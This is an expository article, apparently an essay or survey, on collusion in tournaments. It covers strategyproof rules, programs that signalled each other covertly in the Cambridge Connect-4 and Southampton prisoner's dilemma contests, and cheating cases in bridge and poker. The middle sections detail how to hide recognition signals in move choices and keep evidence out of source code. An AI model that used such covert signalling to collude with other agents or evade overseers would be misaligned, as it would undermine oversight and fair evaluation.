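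Pennock and colleagues conjecture that *λ* = 1 is enough, so teams would no longer gain from colluding once they value their own chances twice as much as a partner's. They found suitable rules for up to six teams by computer search, but the number of possible tournaments grows too fast to search for many more teams. They also found that every earlier rule they examined either needs *λ* to grow with the number of teams or fails no matter how large *λ* is.

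Most of the trouble comes from one tournament, in which each team beats every team ranked below it, except that the weakest team beats the strongest. Schneider and colleagues call the strongest team "superman" and the weakest "kryptonite". Kryptonite has little chance of winning the title, so it has little to lose by throwing its match against superman, which would leave superman undefeated.

Suppose eight teams play a random knockout. One team, superman, beats every team except kryptonite, and kryptonite loses to every team except superman. Superman wins the title unless the two meet in the first round, which happens with probability 1/7. If kryptonite throws that match, the pair's combined chance of the title rises by 1/7. Kryptonite could never win the title itself, so it gives up nothing, and even a very selfish team would have no reason to refuse. Randomised Death Match, which Ding and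 Weinberg (2021) introduced in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, repeatedly picks two surviving teams at random and eliminates the loser. Under this rule, kryptonite has a 1/28 chance of the title, which it gives up if it throws the match, while superman's chance rises by 1/4.

Scoring teams by their wins makes the problem worse. In *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025) consider a rule under which each extra win doubles a team's score, and its chance of winning the tournament is proportional to that score. With eight teams, the scores are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, which total 3. Kryptonite's chance is about 1%, although it beat the best team in the league.

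Their solution is to reward teams for beating strong opponents. A team's new score is twice its old score plus the old scores of all the teams it beat, so kryptonite's score rises from 1/32 to about 1.06, while the team just above it gets only 0.09. Each team's probability of winning is its new score divided by 14, the most that the new scores can total, plus an equal share of any probability left over. This rule is monotone and Condorcet consistent, and it prevents pairwise collusion at *λ* = 11 for any number of teams.

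*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, September 2026) lowered *λ* to 2. Its rule triples the score for each win and adds a bonus for any team that beat an opponent with exactly one loss, because that team could make the opponent undefeated by throwing the match.

The table applies each rule to the superman–kryptonite tournament. The last two columns show how much superman gains for each percentage point kryptonite gives up. A rule works at a given *λ* only if this number is at most *λ* + 1 in every tournament.

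| Rule | Superman's chance, 8 teams | Kryptonite's chance, 8 teams | Gain per point, 8 teams | Gain per point, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery unless a team is undefeated | 12.5% | 12.5% | 7 | 63 |
| Random knockout | 85.7% | 0% | No sacrifice | No sacrifice |
| Randomised Death Match | 75.0% | 3.6% | 7 | 63 |
| Score by number of wins | 33.3% | 1.0% | 64 | Over 10¹⁸ |
| Score by wins and victims (2025) | 31.1% | 10.3% | 6.7 | 9.5 |
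| Score with bonuses (2026) | 44.7% | 21.7% | 2.5 | 2.8 |

With eight teams, the 2025 rule is barely better than a lottery on this measure. Its advantage is that the ratio stays bounded as the league grows. It remains an open question whether any rule works for all league sizes at a *λ* between 1 and 2.

The limit of 1/3 also does little to restrain weak teams, since even a small gain may be many times their original chance of winning. In one four-team example, a pair colluding in a random knockout can go from no chance of the title to one chance in three. Ding and colleagues proved that Randomised Death Match never lets a pair multiply its combined chance by more than 3/2, which is the best factor any Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee.

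### How easily a coalition can find a manipulation

A profitable manipulation would matter less if nobody could find it. *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions* (Russell and Walsh, 2009) shows that a coalition can find one quickly in a knockout with a published bracket. The algorithm works upward from the first round and lists every team that could advance from each match, either on merit or because an opponent in the coalition throws it.

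In Murdoch and Zieliński's four-player knockout, where Alice loses to Carol on purpose to help Bob, either Alice or Carol can win the first match. Dave plays the winner. He beats Alice but loses to Carol, so either Dave or Carol can reach the final. Bob beats Carol, so he can become champion if she is his opponent there. The number of comparisons needed to find the possible champions this way grows only with the square of the number of teams.

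The points system determines how hard it is for a coalition to work out how to make a chosen team win a round robin. A coalition can do this quickly if every match awards the same total number of points and allows every whole-number split of them, as win–loss scoring does. Chess scoring also meets these conditions once its points are doubled to remove the halves. For any other system, including football's three-point rule, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. That difficulty does not protect a small football group, because four teams play only six matches with three possible outcomes each. A computer can check all 729 combinations immediately.

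Russell and Walsh also show how to find the fewest games that colluders must throw to get the result they want, in both knockouts and win–loss round robins. Colluders would want to know this because each thrown game may require a bribe and adds to the risk of detection.

### How far the limits apply to real competitions

Real matches are uncertain, whereas the model treats the outcome of every honest match as fixed and known. Schneider and colleagues proved that uncertainty cannot make a rule more manipulable than its worst fixed case. Ding and Weinberg showed how much it helps. If results are independent and no team wins any match with probability above 1/2 + *ε*, the best achievable limit for pairs falls from 1/3 to

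*ε*/3 + 2*ε*²/3.

The three-team cycle gives the same formula. Suppose each favourite wins with probability *p* = 1/2 + *ε*, and C agrees to lose to A in a random knockout. B then wins the title with probability (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*)/3, compared with 1/3 if everyone plays honestly. The difference is the gain in A and C's combined chance of winning the title. It is four percentage points when favourites win 60% of the time, and the full 1/3 when they always win. Close competition therefore protects a tournament best before its results are known.

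The single prize matters just as much. If the organiser instead divides the prize money in proportion to wins, an undefeated team still earns the most, and a thrown match only moves money from one partner to another. Prizes for finishing positions can also avoid rewarding collusion if the gaps between them are equal and the organiser uses a suitable ranking rule. A qualification line, such as the one at stake when West Germany played Austria in 1982, makes the gaps very unequal because only finishing above it has any value.

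The coalition in the model is also weaker than a real one. The limits described here cover only matches between partners, but Alice helped Bob by losing to Carol, an outsider. Russell and Walsh allow such throws, though they study whether a manipulation exists, not how much a rule could limit the gain.

All the limits describe the worst possible set of results, not how often such results occur. In *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?* (2024), Schvartzman suggests this as one reason collusion seems rarer in high-stakes sport than the theory allows, and adds that teams may be selfish enough to weigh their own sacrifice above a partner's gain. Pennock and colleagues likewise take the rarity of collusion as a sign that most teams do not value a partner's title as much as their own.

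Both explanations are plausible, but the rarity of known cases doesn't show which is right, and some collusion surely goes unnoticed. Selfishness also protects less against collusion when partners can share the proceeds. Ding and Weinberg give the example of two esports teams with the same sponsor, which collects the prize money whichever team wins. A side payment can have a similar effect on two unrelated teams.

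## Programs that recognise partners and lose to them

The theory of tournament rules assumes that colluding teams know each other, but computer programs often cannot tell whom they are playing, because the organiser gives them only the opponent's moves. In two contests, in 2002 and 2004, the winning team's programs had to identify their partners from those moves alone, and the teams later published how they did it.

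### The Cambridge Connect-4 contest

In 2002 the Cambridge University Computing Society held a contest for programs that play Connect-4, with an Xbox as the prize. Players take turns dropping tokens into the columns of an upright board, and the first to line up four wins. In the ordinary game, the player who starts can force a win. The society let players pass so that entrants could not copy a known strategy, but it did not foresee that this would leave neither side able to force a win. Murdoch and Zieliński found a simple way never to lose. They grouped squares on the board into pairs, and whenever the opponent took one square of a pair, their program took the other. They chose the pairs so that these replies would always stop the opponent from completing a line.

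If every good program can force a draw, a few deliberate losses can decide the contest. Every program played every other in a league, with two points for a win and one for a draw, and the top five went on to a knockout. Each person could enter ten programs, so three members of one research group had 30 between them. The rules let entrants share an algorithm but not code, so each of the three wrote their own version in a different programming language.

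The group gave its programs three roles. Two "Foxes" were the intended winners. Twenty-four "Chickens" played outsiders for a draw and lost to the group's better-placed programs. Four "Roosters" beat the Chickens but lost to the Foxes. Collusion is of little use in the knockout, so the group added the Roosters to help fill all five places and keep strong outsiders out. Processor time broke ties in the knockout, but speeding up a program by hand takes a long time, so the group did this only for the Foxes. If an outsider still qualified, the Roosters would lose to the Foxes so that a fast program would face it.

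### A signal in the choice of move

The contest banned open communication to stop programs from getting help from people or more powerful computers, but its rules did not mention collusion between entrants. Pausing before a move would have been an unreliable signal, because the society planned to run the final stages live and might have altered the timing, so the group hid its signal in the moves instead.

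The drawing method often left several equally good moves. Suppose there were four, in columns 1, 3, 4 and 6. A program could send the number 3 by playing the third of them, column 4, without weakening its position. The group's programs shared a secret starting number for a pseudorandom generator, which produces a random-looking sequence that anyone with the starting number can reproduce. Each program played the moves the generator picked and checked whether its opponent was doing the same.

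After ten moves, a helper decided whether its opponent was a partner. If all the opponent's moves had fitted, the helper passed for the rest of the game and let the opponent build a line of four. By then the drawing method allowed between 960 and 5,760 different sequences, depending on the roles of the two programs. An outsider that used the same method and chose at random among the equivalent moves would be mistaken for a partner with a probability of at most 1 in 960. This figure depends on outsiders choosing at random, which nobody could check beforehand. Missing a real partner was less of a worry, because the group could play all the games between its own programs before the contest.

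The Foxes did not need to recognise their partners, since the losing program recognised the Fox and lost deliberately. Leaving out the detection code saved processor time. Murdoch and Zieliński point out that it also meant an organiser who read the winner's source code would find no evidence of collusion.

### Checking the lead against the final table

Weak outsiders reduce the lead that *c* helpers give a Fox. A strong outsider beats them, whereas a Fox, which plays only for a draw, usually draws. Murdoch and Zieliński call the weak entrants "Rabbits", and they help strong outsiders just as Chickens help Foxes, although nobody has planned it. If there are *r* of them, and a win earns *w* points and a draw *d*, the Fox's lead is

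(*c* − *r*)(*w* − *d*).

The group had 28 helpers and the contest had six weak outsiders, so the predicted lead is 22 points if each pair meets once. The final table lists 84 results for nearly every program, or two against each of its 42 opponents. Doubling the prediction gives 44 points, and the actual lead was 43.

| Place | Program | Won | Drawn | Lost | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Foxes | 58 | 26 | 0 | 142 |
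| 3 | Best Rooster | 51 | 29 | 4 | 131 |
| 5 | Last to qualify (Rooster) | 49 | 31 | 4 | 129 |
| 7 | Best outsider | 16 | 67 | 0 | 99 |
| 14 | Best Chicken | 3 | 69 | 12 | 75 |
| 37 | Last Chicken | 0 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 43 | Last outsider | 1 | 52 | 31 | 54 |

The formula's agreement with the results is partly luck. It predicts 140 points for a Fox and 96 for a strong outsider. Both scored slightly more because they beat a few programs that the formula predicts they will draw with, and the two errors almost cancelled out.

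The same reasoning applies to the Roosters. Each beat 24 Chickens and lost to two Foxes, so with six weak outsiders its lead should be 24 − 2 − 6 = 16 points, or 32 when doubled. The fifth-placed Rooster finished 30 points ahead of the best outsider. The group therefore took every place in the knockout and won the contest. By the same formula, a Fox without helpers would have finished 12 points behind a strong outsider.

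### Southampton and the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two years later, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and two colleagues restaged Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament for its twentieth anniversary. They let people enter more than one program and added a league with noise, in which a program sometimes made the opposite move to the one it had chosen. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report entering four teams of 28 programs from the University of Southampton, a total of 112, or just over half of the tournament's 223 entries. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives the number as 60, but the rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also count 112.

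Rogers and colleagues describe a team made up of a leader and ordinary members. Each program opens with a fixed series of moves, then bases its later moves on how its opponent played.

| | Against a leader | Against a member | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cooperates | Always defects | Plays tit for tat |
| **Member** | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always defects |

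The leader and the members use different openings. Each pair of programs meets only once, so an outsider has almost no chance of learning the leader's opening and using it to exploit the members. A member also starts to defect if a supposed fellow member stops cooperating.

Members help their leader by letting it score more at their expense and by holding down outsiders' scores. With Axelrod's payoffs and 200 rounds, a leader takes about 1,000 points from each member, instead of the 600 it would get from mutual cooperation. An outsider gets only about 200 from the same member. Each member therefore puts the leader about 800 points ahead of a cooperative outsider, half through its sacrifice and half through its hostility to outsiders. The Chickens in Cambridge could offer only the sacrifice, because they had no way of beating a competent opponent.

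Southampton took the top three places in the league without noise. Its best program scored 117,057 points and the other two about 110,500 each. GRIM, a standard program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects, came fourth with 100,611, 14% less than the winner. According to Grossman, many of the other Southampton programs finished at the bottom of the table. The University of Southampton announced that its programs could "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise".

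### Getting the signal through noise

Without noise, an outsider is less likely to match a longer opening by accident, but a longer opening leaves fewer rounds to help the leader. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, the best length was about seven moves. Noise adds another drawback, because a single wrong move can make partners fail to recognise each other.

Suppose the opening has *L* moves and each move goes wrong with probability *γ*. The team uses two of the 2ᴸ possible openings, so a program identifies an outsider with probability 1 − 2/2ᴸ, averaged over all choices of opening. Two partners recognise each other only if no move in either opening goes wrong, which has probability (1 − *γ*)²ᴸ. If one move in ten goes wrong, partners with a seven-move opening recognise each other less than a quarter of the time, and the best length falls to three.

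Error-correcting codes solve much of this problem. They add extra moves to the message so the receiver can work out what the sender meant even if some moves are wrong. A Hamming code turns a four-move message into seven moves and can correct one error. The BCH code that the team used later turns five moves into 15 and can correct three errors. These are the results when one move in ten goes wrong.

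| Opening | Moves played | Outsider correctly identified | Partners recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves, no code | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Seven moves, no code | 7 | 98% | 23% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| BCH code | 15 | 94% | 89% |

The team still had to choose which code words its programs would open with. If an outsider's usual first moves are close to a code word, one noisy move may lead the programs to mistake it for a partner. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) explain in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Tournament* that they tested every candidate code word against 18 standard strategies and kept the two that led to the fewest mistakes.

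Southampton used the Hamming code in 2004. In 2005 it entered a single team of 20 programs with the BCH code and won the noisy league again, 5% ahead of the runner-up, although many more entrants brought teams than in 2004. The other teams did much worse with noise than without it, which suggests that the code made a difference. Au and Nau's independent program came third, and they calculate in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006) that it would have won if no team had had more than ten programs.

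### Which ranking counts

Slany and Kienreich report their 2004 results separately for individual programs and for groups, and claim first place among the individuals for their entry OmegaTitForTat, which plays tit for tat but occasionally forgives a defection. It finished fifth, seven points behind GRIM. But GRIM had played 0.92% more games on average, and correcting for this would put OmegaTitForTat ahead with about 101,530 points. They add that Southampton's members unintentionally helped GRIM. Half the field defected constantly against outsiders, and GRIM responded to the first defection by defecting for the rest of the match, while OmegaTitForTat kept losing points trying to restore cooperation. If they are right, the helpers distorted the ranking even among programs outside the team.

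They also claim to have had the better group strategy. One of their groups had an "Emperor" and more than 11,000 numbered clones, of which the organisers admitted one. They calculate that with 100 more helpers, their best leader would have beaten Southampton's by 196,291 points to 137,057. For each helper, the calculation simply adds 1,000 points to their own leader's score and 200 to everyone else's. It is probably about right, and it shows that the number of programs the organisers accepted mattered far more than strategy in the contest between the two groups.

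Others questioned whether Southampton had beaten tit for tat in any interesting sense. Princeton CITP's blog post *Tit for Tat* (October 2004) argues that the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit for tat, so the team would have earned a higher total if all its programs had played tit for tat. On this view, the team had found a clever way to exploit a rule that rewards only the top score. Patri Friedman, commenting on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), added that the extra entries required no resources, whereas soldiers and other people who sacrifice themselves for a group use up resources before they do so.

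Before these criticisms appeared, Kendall had told Grossman that the rules did not forbid the strategy, although he accepted that multiple entries made it hard to say whether it would have beaten tit for tat in Axelrod's original tournament. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, said that the team had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20. Another of Bertram's commenters pointed out that in many real-life contests only the winner gains much. These remarks are a better defence of the team's conduct than of the ranking. A reader of the Princeton post aptly suggested that the result might reveal a great deal about collusion in tournaments but little about the prisoner's dilemma.

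*Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, raises a separate objection, that the helper programs have no incentive to sacrifice their scores. A mutant that recognised its leader and defected against it, but played tit for tat with everyone else, would score more than an obedient helper. In a population where high scorers multiply, such mutants should replace the helpers, and the leaders would then lose their advantage.

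This is a strong argument against expecting the strategy in nature, but it hardly applies to a programming contest. The people who wrote the helper programs do not need those programs to score well, as long as they share the credit for the win. Independent contestants would need a side payment.

The helpers also do better than the objection assumes when there is noise. Rogers and colleagues simulated a team of five with the BCH code among 18 standard strategies. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, the other four about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. Most programs start retaliating after an accidental defection, whereas team members go on cooperating, and they gained more points from this than they gave up to help their leader. The team averaged 2.35, while five tit-for-tat programs would probably have managed only about 2.25, because noise lowers the scores of two such programs playing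 each other towards that of random play. The Princeton objection therefore seems to fail in this setting, though it may well be right about the league without noise.

Jennings told Grossman that early results suggested the strategy was stable under evolution if enough colluders were present at the start. Later work supports part of this. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, trained three programs to take over simulated populations in which higher scorers reproduce more often. Two of them developed a recognition signal that nobody had designed. One cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates only with opponents that made the same moves. Programs with such signals were the best at resisting invaders. But these partners cooperate as equals, so the result supports the value of recognising partners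 without showing that deliberately losing to them is stable.

### Removing the lowest scorers

An evaluator could try to cancel the helpers' effect after the contest. Murdoch and Zieliński rescored the Connect-4 league with a method borrowed from single transferable vote elections. It removes the lowest-scoring programs, deletes all their results, recalculates the table and repeats until it can remove no more. The Chickens scored poorly, so the method removed them and the extra wins they had given the Foxes.

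This removed the advantage but did not produce a winner. The Foxes and all seven strong outsiders remained at the end, and the method could not separate them because they all drew with each other. It may also be open to manipulation, because helpers can still influence the order in which programs drop out.

Removing low scorers also relies on helpers finishing near the bottom, and in a noisy prisoner's dilemma they don't. Rogers and colleagues simulated a format that replays the league after removing the program with the lowest total so far. A team of three won every time under this format, compared with 86% of ordinary noisy leagues. Outsiders were removed first, so the team made up a growing share of the field. When the format instead removed the program with the lowest score in the latest league alone, the same team won 49% of the time. Much of that drop came from the extra luck in judging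 programs on a single league, so it does not mean that the format had identified the helpers.

### Whether an organiser can recognise a disguised team

Slany and Kienreich also tested whether the organisers would notice a hidden team. They invented a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and submitted two programs in his name that cooperated with their own group. They put a few spelling and grammar mistakes in the covering email to make it more convincing. The organisers accepted the programs, apparently without suspecting anything. A team can also hide its pattern of play, for example by having helpers defect against their leader now and then, but the leader gets one point instead of five in each such round.

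No general method can detect collusion from source code. The proof uses a deliberately simple definition, in which two programs collude if, after a given number of opening moves, one defects for a given number of rounds while the other cooperates throughout. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop or run forever.

No perfect detector of collusion exists. For any program M, one can build a program A that first runs M and, if M stops, cooperates once and then defects, and a program B that always cooperates. A and B fit the definition of collusion exactly when M stops, so a perfect detector could decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

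The proof is correct but has little bearing on a real contest. It relies on a program that may compute forever before its first move, which an organiser who sets a time limit would disqualify. With a time limit and a fixed number of rounds, the organiser can determine whether two programs fit the definition by having them play each other, as a round robin already does for every pair. Helpers also have to lose during the contest to be useful, so the pattern must appear in the records even if it is hidden in the source code. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that works on most programs.

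It is harder to decide whether a pattern shows collusion. Slany and Kienreich admit that their definition would also include a program that always defects and an unrelated one that always cooperates. They had the same difficulty with a 2005 league that allowed only one program per team. OmegaTitForTat came a close second to APavlov, and two low-scoring entries had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected, according to the records. Those entries did not do this for some standard programs, which made them look like planted helpers.

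But the two entries had treated OmegaTitForTat the same way, and its authors knew they had not colluded. OmegaTitForTat and, to judge by its name, APavlov both try to restore cooperation after a run of defections. These attempts had probably triggered a weakness in the two entries by chance. Slany and Kienreich concluded that APavlov was most likely innocent.

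## Sharing hidden information in bridge, poker and esports

When a game hides cards or positions, partners can gain by secretly sharing information that lets one of them make a better decision. Neither has to lose on purpose, whereas the helper programs in Cambridge and Southampton had to lose games to help their partners.

Contract bridge shows how much a small message can help. Four players form two partnerships and hold 13 cards each, which they play in tricks of one card per player. They first bid to name the trump suit, which beats the other suits, and the highest bid becomes a contract to win a certain number of tricks. One member of the side that won the bidding, the declarer, plays both that side's hands, and the other pair defends. A defender plays the first card, the opening lead, before seeing any hand but their own.

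Suppose the contract is four spades, and the defender on lead must choose between a heart and a diamond. One choice defeats the contract by one trick and the other lets it succeed, depending on which ace the defender's partner holds. At the lower of bridge's two scoring levels, the defenders lose 420 points if the contract succeeds and gain 50 if it fails. If the partner is equally likely to hold either ace, they average −185. A secret signal meaning "heart" or "diamond", which is one bit of information, raises the average to +50, so it is worth 235 points. If the bidding has already made one suit 80% likely to be right, the same signal is worth only 94 points.

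### What bridge partners may tell each other

Bridge partners may exchange a great deal of information, but only through their bids and the cards they play. In the common Blackwood convention, a player bids four no-trump to ask how many aces their partner holds, and a reply of five diamonds means one.

Defenders also have conventions, and many lead the fourth-highest card of a long suit. If that card is a seven, the suit contains seven higher cards, from the eight to the ace. The leader holds three of them, so the other three hands must contain four. The leader's partner can see their own hand and the declarer's partner's, which lies face up after the lead, so they can work out how many of the four cards the declarer has. The declarer can make the same calculation about the leader's partner's hand, because the convention is public. Tournament pairs list their agreements on a form that opponents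 may read.

Players also give away information by accident. If a player hesitates, the opponents are allowed to draw conclusions from it, but the player's partner is not. The laws of bridge describe exchanging information by unauthorised prearranged methods, such as a secret code, as "the gravest possible offence".

A bridge partnership that uses a secret code is a single contestant using a forbidden channel against its opponents, although bridge officials call this "collusive cheating". Because partners are meant to cooperate, good coordination between them is not evidence of cheating. An investigator has to show that one partner knew something the bids and cards could not have revealed.

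Bridge organisers have tried to block forbidden signals one method at a time. *Some Very Dirty Tricks* (Colapinto, 2016) describes how they put screens across the table after accusations of finger signals in 1965, and barriers under it after accusations of foot signals in 1975. In 2013 investigators accused two German doctors of coughing in code. The doctors denied it, but the authorities banned them from playing together for life. Bob Hamman, a former world champion, told Colapinto that no such barrier can stop a determined adversary.

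### The position of the board

In August 2015 the Norwegian professional Boye Brogeland publicly accused Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, two young Israelis who had been his teammates, of cheating. His evidence was a collection of hands in which they had made illogical plays that worked. Schneier (2016) explains in *Cheating at Professional Bridge* that a pair reveals that it is cheating if it consistently makes plays that should fail given the information it is supposed to have but succeed given where the cards are.

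Kit Woolsey, an American player and statistician who had analysed the coughing case, was not convinced, because Brogeland had picked out suspicious hands and any pair that plays enough will have some lucky successes.

Brogeland had also posted three videos from the 2014 European championship and asked other players to explain one of Fisher's leads. Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish professional, noticed that Schwartz had put the board, a flat holder for the cards, a few inches to one side of its usual place. Fisher had put it in the same spot on the previous hand, and both times the pair led a heart. Cullin watched more matches and worked out that the players used four board positions to tell each other which of the four suits to lead. They put the board in the centre for a diamond, pushed it through to the partner's side for a spade, and put it to the left of the opening in the screen for a heart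 or to the right for a club.

Cullin tested the code by asking his girlfriend, who does not play cards, to predict the leads, and he told Colapinto that she was right every time. The test was informal, but it required no judgement about bridge, and Woolsey soon published an analysis that supported the code. When the pair were not defending, and so had no lead to signal, they cleared the table in the ordinary way. If they had simply been careless with the board, they would have been careless on those hands too.

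Fisher and Schwartz denied cheating, but three authorities found against them. In *EBL Disciplinary Commission 19.05.2016* (2016), the European Bridge League announced five-year individual bans and a lifetime ban on playing together. According to the bridge news site Neapolitan Club, the Israeli federation's ethics committee also found them guilty, the federation renounced two European titles, and the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) expelled them, citing "overwhelming evidence".

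In another case, Neapolitan Club reports, the Germans Josef Piekarek and Alexander Smirnov admitted placing their bidding cards in particular positions to show the strength of their hands. Their confession shows that such codes exist at the top of the game, but not that any other pair used one.

### The orientation of a card

The case against Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then the two top-ranked players in the world, relied much more on statistics. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch physicist and amateur player, noticed in videos of the 2014 European championship that they laid some opening leads vertically and others horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the leader held another high honour (an ace, king or queen) in the same suit.

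Woolsey added a second condition, that a player would also place the card vertically when leading their only card in a suit, if the contract had trumps. His version predicted the orientation of 82 of 85 leads. If orientation were a coin toss unrelated to the cards, the probability of three misses or fewer would be

(1 + 85 + 3,570 + 98,770) / 2⁸⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²¹.

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three misses.

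The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) sets out the evidence from both sides. Nicolas Hammond, an expert for the European league, classified 112 leads from all 13 of the pair's matches. Only seven were single-card leads, too few to test Woolsey's second condition, so the league dropped it. The table gives Hammond's counts for the first condition, including the single-card leads.

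| | Another high honour in the suit | No other high honour |
|---|---|---|
| **Vertical** | 42 | 5 |
| **Horizontal** | 3 | 62 |

Hammond took the 47 vertical leads as given, so he did not have to assume that vertical and horizontal were equally likely. He calculated that a random selection of 47 leads from the 112 would include exactly 42 of the 45 with an honour about once in 675 billion billion selections.

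### What the numbers left open

Marjolaine Viret, an expert for the players, pointed out that such figures give the probability of the data if the players were innocent, not the probability that they were innocent given the data. The calculation also rules out only chance, not biased classification of the cards or an unconscious habit.

The defence's main statistical objection was that the accusers had tested the code on the same videos in which they had found it, and someone who tries enough rules will eventually find one that fits. As an example, the defence proposed an alternative code with four conditions, one of which was that the suit contained both an ace and a four. Greg Lawler, a mathematician advising the league, had tried to allow for such searching. He assumed that the players might favour one orientation up to 60% of the time, which put the probability of getting Woolsey's result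 by chance below 10⁻¹⁴. Even if the accusers had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit so well was below 10⁻⁸. But nobody knows how many codes people would have considered, so testing the code on new videos is a better answer to the objection.

Mevius had used six of the 13 matches. The other seven contained 63 leads, from which the league removed three single-card leads and one card that a player had moved repeatedly. Of the remaining 59, all 27 vertical leads came with an honour and none of the 32 horizontal leads did. Coin tosses would match all 59 about once in 580 million billion attempts. Removing the single-card leads is open to criticism, because the idea that they were special came partly from some of these matches. But even if all three are counted as misses, the probability is about one in 100,000 billion.

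Biased classification does not explain the pattern well either. An expert for the players measured the angles by computer, and his results differed from Hammond's on only one card. Of 113 cards, 98 lay within 20 degrees of horizontal or vertical, and none lay between 40 and 50 degrees. Even if all 15 of the more diagonal cards had contradicted the code, at least 89 of the 112 leads would still have matched it. Random coin flips would produce that many matches about once in eight billion attempts.

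### Why the court annulled the ban

The European league banned each player for five years and the partnership for life. In January 2018 a majority of the court's three arbitrators annulled the decision. The league had to prove its case to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction". This standard falls between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it becomes stricter the more serious the accusation is. The league also had to prove that a particular prearranged code existed.

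The majority doubted that the alleged code would work, because diagonal cards would be ambiguous and the eight mismatches would mislead the partner. But an unreliable signal can still be valuable, which weakens this argument. In Hammond's table, the leader had another honour 40% of the time overall, but 89% after a vertical card and 5% after a horizontal one.

The bridge evidence gave the defence more support. The defence's expert had studied more than 50 hands and found 21 in which the code could not be applied and five in which the partner's play made no sense for someone who had received the signal. The league's expert had reviewed no more than ten hands and could only guess at the reasons. The 21 hands are not surprising, because a partner will often learn nothing new from a signal, as in the example where the bidding had already made one suit likely. The other five are harder to explain,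 although partners might ignore a signal to avoid suspicion.

The players also used a lawful system, Slavinsky leads, that treats the jack as an honour, whereas the alleged code did not. The majority thought the two would contradict each other, though in principle they could complement each other. If the lawful signal showed an honour and the card's orientation denied an ace, king or queen, the honour would have to be the jack. But the league's expert admitted that he did not know the system well enough to explain how the players would have combined the signals.

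The majority also rejected the new data. Its specific criticisms mainly concerned 20 further leads from a 2013 tournament, whose videos were too poor to show the orientation reliably. These criticisms do not explain the 59 matches out of 59 at the European championship. The published figures make coincidence very hard to believe, but the league had not convincingly explained how the players used the information.

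The court said the result "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing", according to the European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018). The Italian federation later cancelled its own three-year suspension of the pair, Neapolitan Club reports, but the European league kept excluding them from its events, according to IMP's *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018). NextDraft's *Bridge of Sighs* cites a New Yorker report that thirty teams later refused to play in a tournament when they faced the possibility of playing against Fantoni.

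### Bridge moves online

The pandemic moved most elite bridge online in 2020, removing the screens, cameras and officials in the room. Partners at home could phone each other. A player could also cheat alone by opening a second account and watching as a spectator, who sees every hand. This is not collusion, but it contradicts the older view, which ACBL expresses about casual bridge for stakes, that a lone player can hardly cheat effectively without marking or manipulating the cards.

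The University of Cincinnati's *After year of ‘rampant’ cheating, elite bridge tries to clean up* (2021), a summary of a New York Times report, describes how cheating consumed the highest levels of the game and how top players became more willing to talk about it. De Botton writes in *Bridge* (2022) that world champions were among the cheats. The Norwegian players Brogeland and Thomas Charlsen analysed the hands of suspected players and effectively barred them from a new event, the World Bridge Tour.

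Investigators of online bridge have no gestures to film, so they have to work from the bids and cards. *The amount of luck in competitive bridge* (Chiu, 2020) describes a report in which leading players examined many hands played by a world-class player whom they accused of cheating. They compared his statistics with those of other top players, but much of the analysis depended on their judgement of each hand.

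This kind of evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose that in some type of hand, honest experts find the winning lead half the time and a cheating pair finds it 60% of the time. Over 225 such hands, the cheating pair would average 135 successes, which an honest expert would reach by luck about once in 600 attempts. That is enough for suspicion, but if investigators examine thousands of players, several honest ones will look just as bad. The film of Fantoni and Nunes yielded a far smaller probability from only 59 leads because it recorded the alleged signal, not just its effect on the score.

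Zeckhauser, in *Cheating Detection*, argues that existing methods fail to punish cheats, deter them or clear the wrongly accused. Most successful cases involved top players, and ordinary cheats know that nobody is likely to be watching.

### Shared cards and soft play in poker

Poker players aren't allowed partners, so any private exchange about their cards is collusion. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. Suppose a player has two hearts, the first four shared cards include two more, and a fifth heart would win the hand. The player can see six cards, and nine of the other 46 are hearts, so the chance of winning is 19.6%. If calling a bet costs 20 chips and the pot already holds 90, the call gains 1.5 chips on average.

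If a partner secretly reveals that they have thrown away two hearts, only seven of the remaining 44 cards can help. The chance falls to 15.9%, and the same call loses 2.5 chips on average. The player can avoid that loss by folding, and the partner gives up nothing by sending the message. Partners can also raise in turn to push a third player out of a hand.

Soft play means going easy on a nominal opponent. It helps players most in tournaments, where survival is worth more than chips. Suppose four players with equal stacks remain and the last three will each win an identical prize. If all four are equally good, any two of them can expect to win an average of one and a half prizes between them. If those two bet everything against each other, one is eliminated and they win only one prize between them, while the other two players are each certain of a prize.

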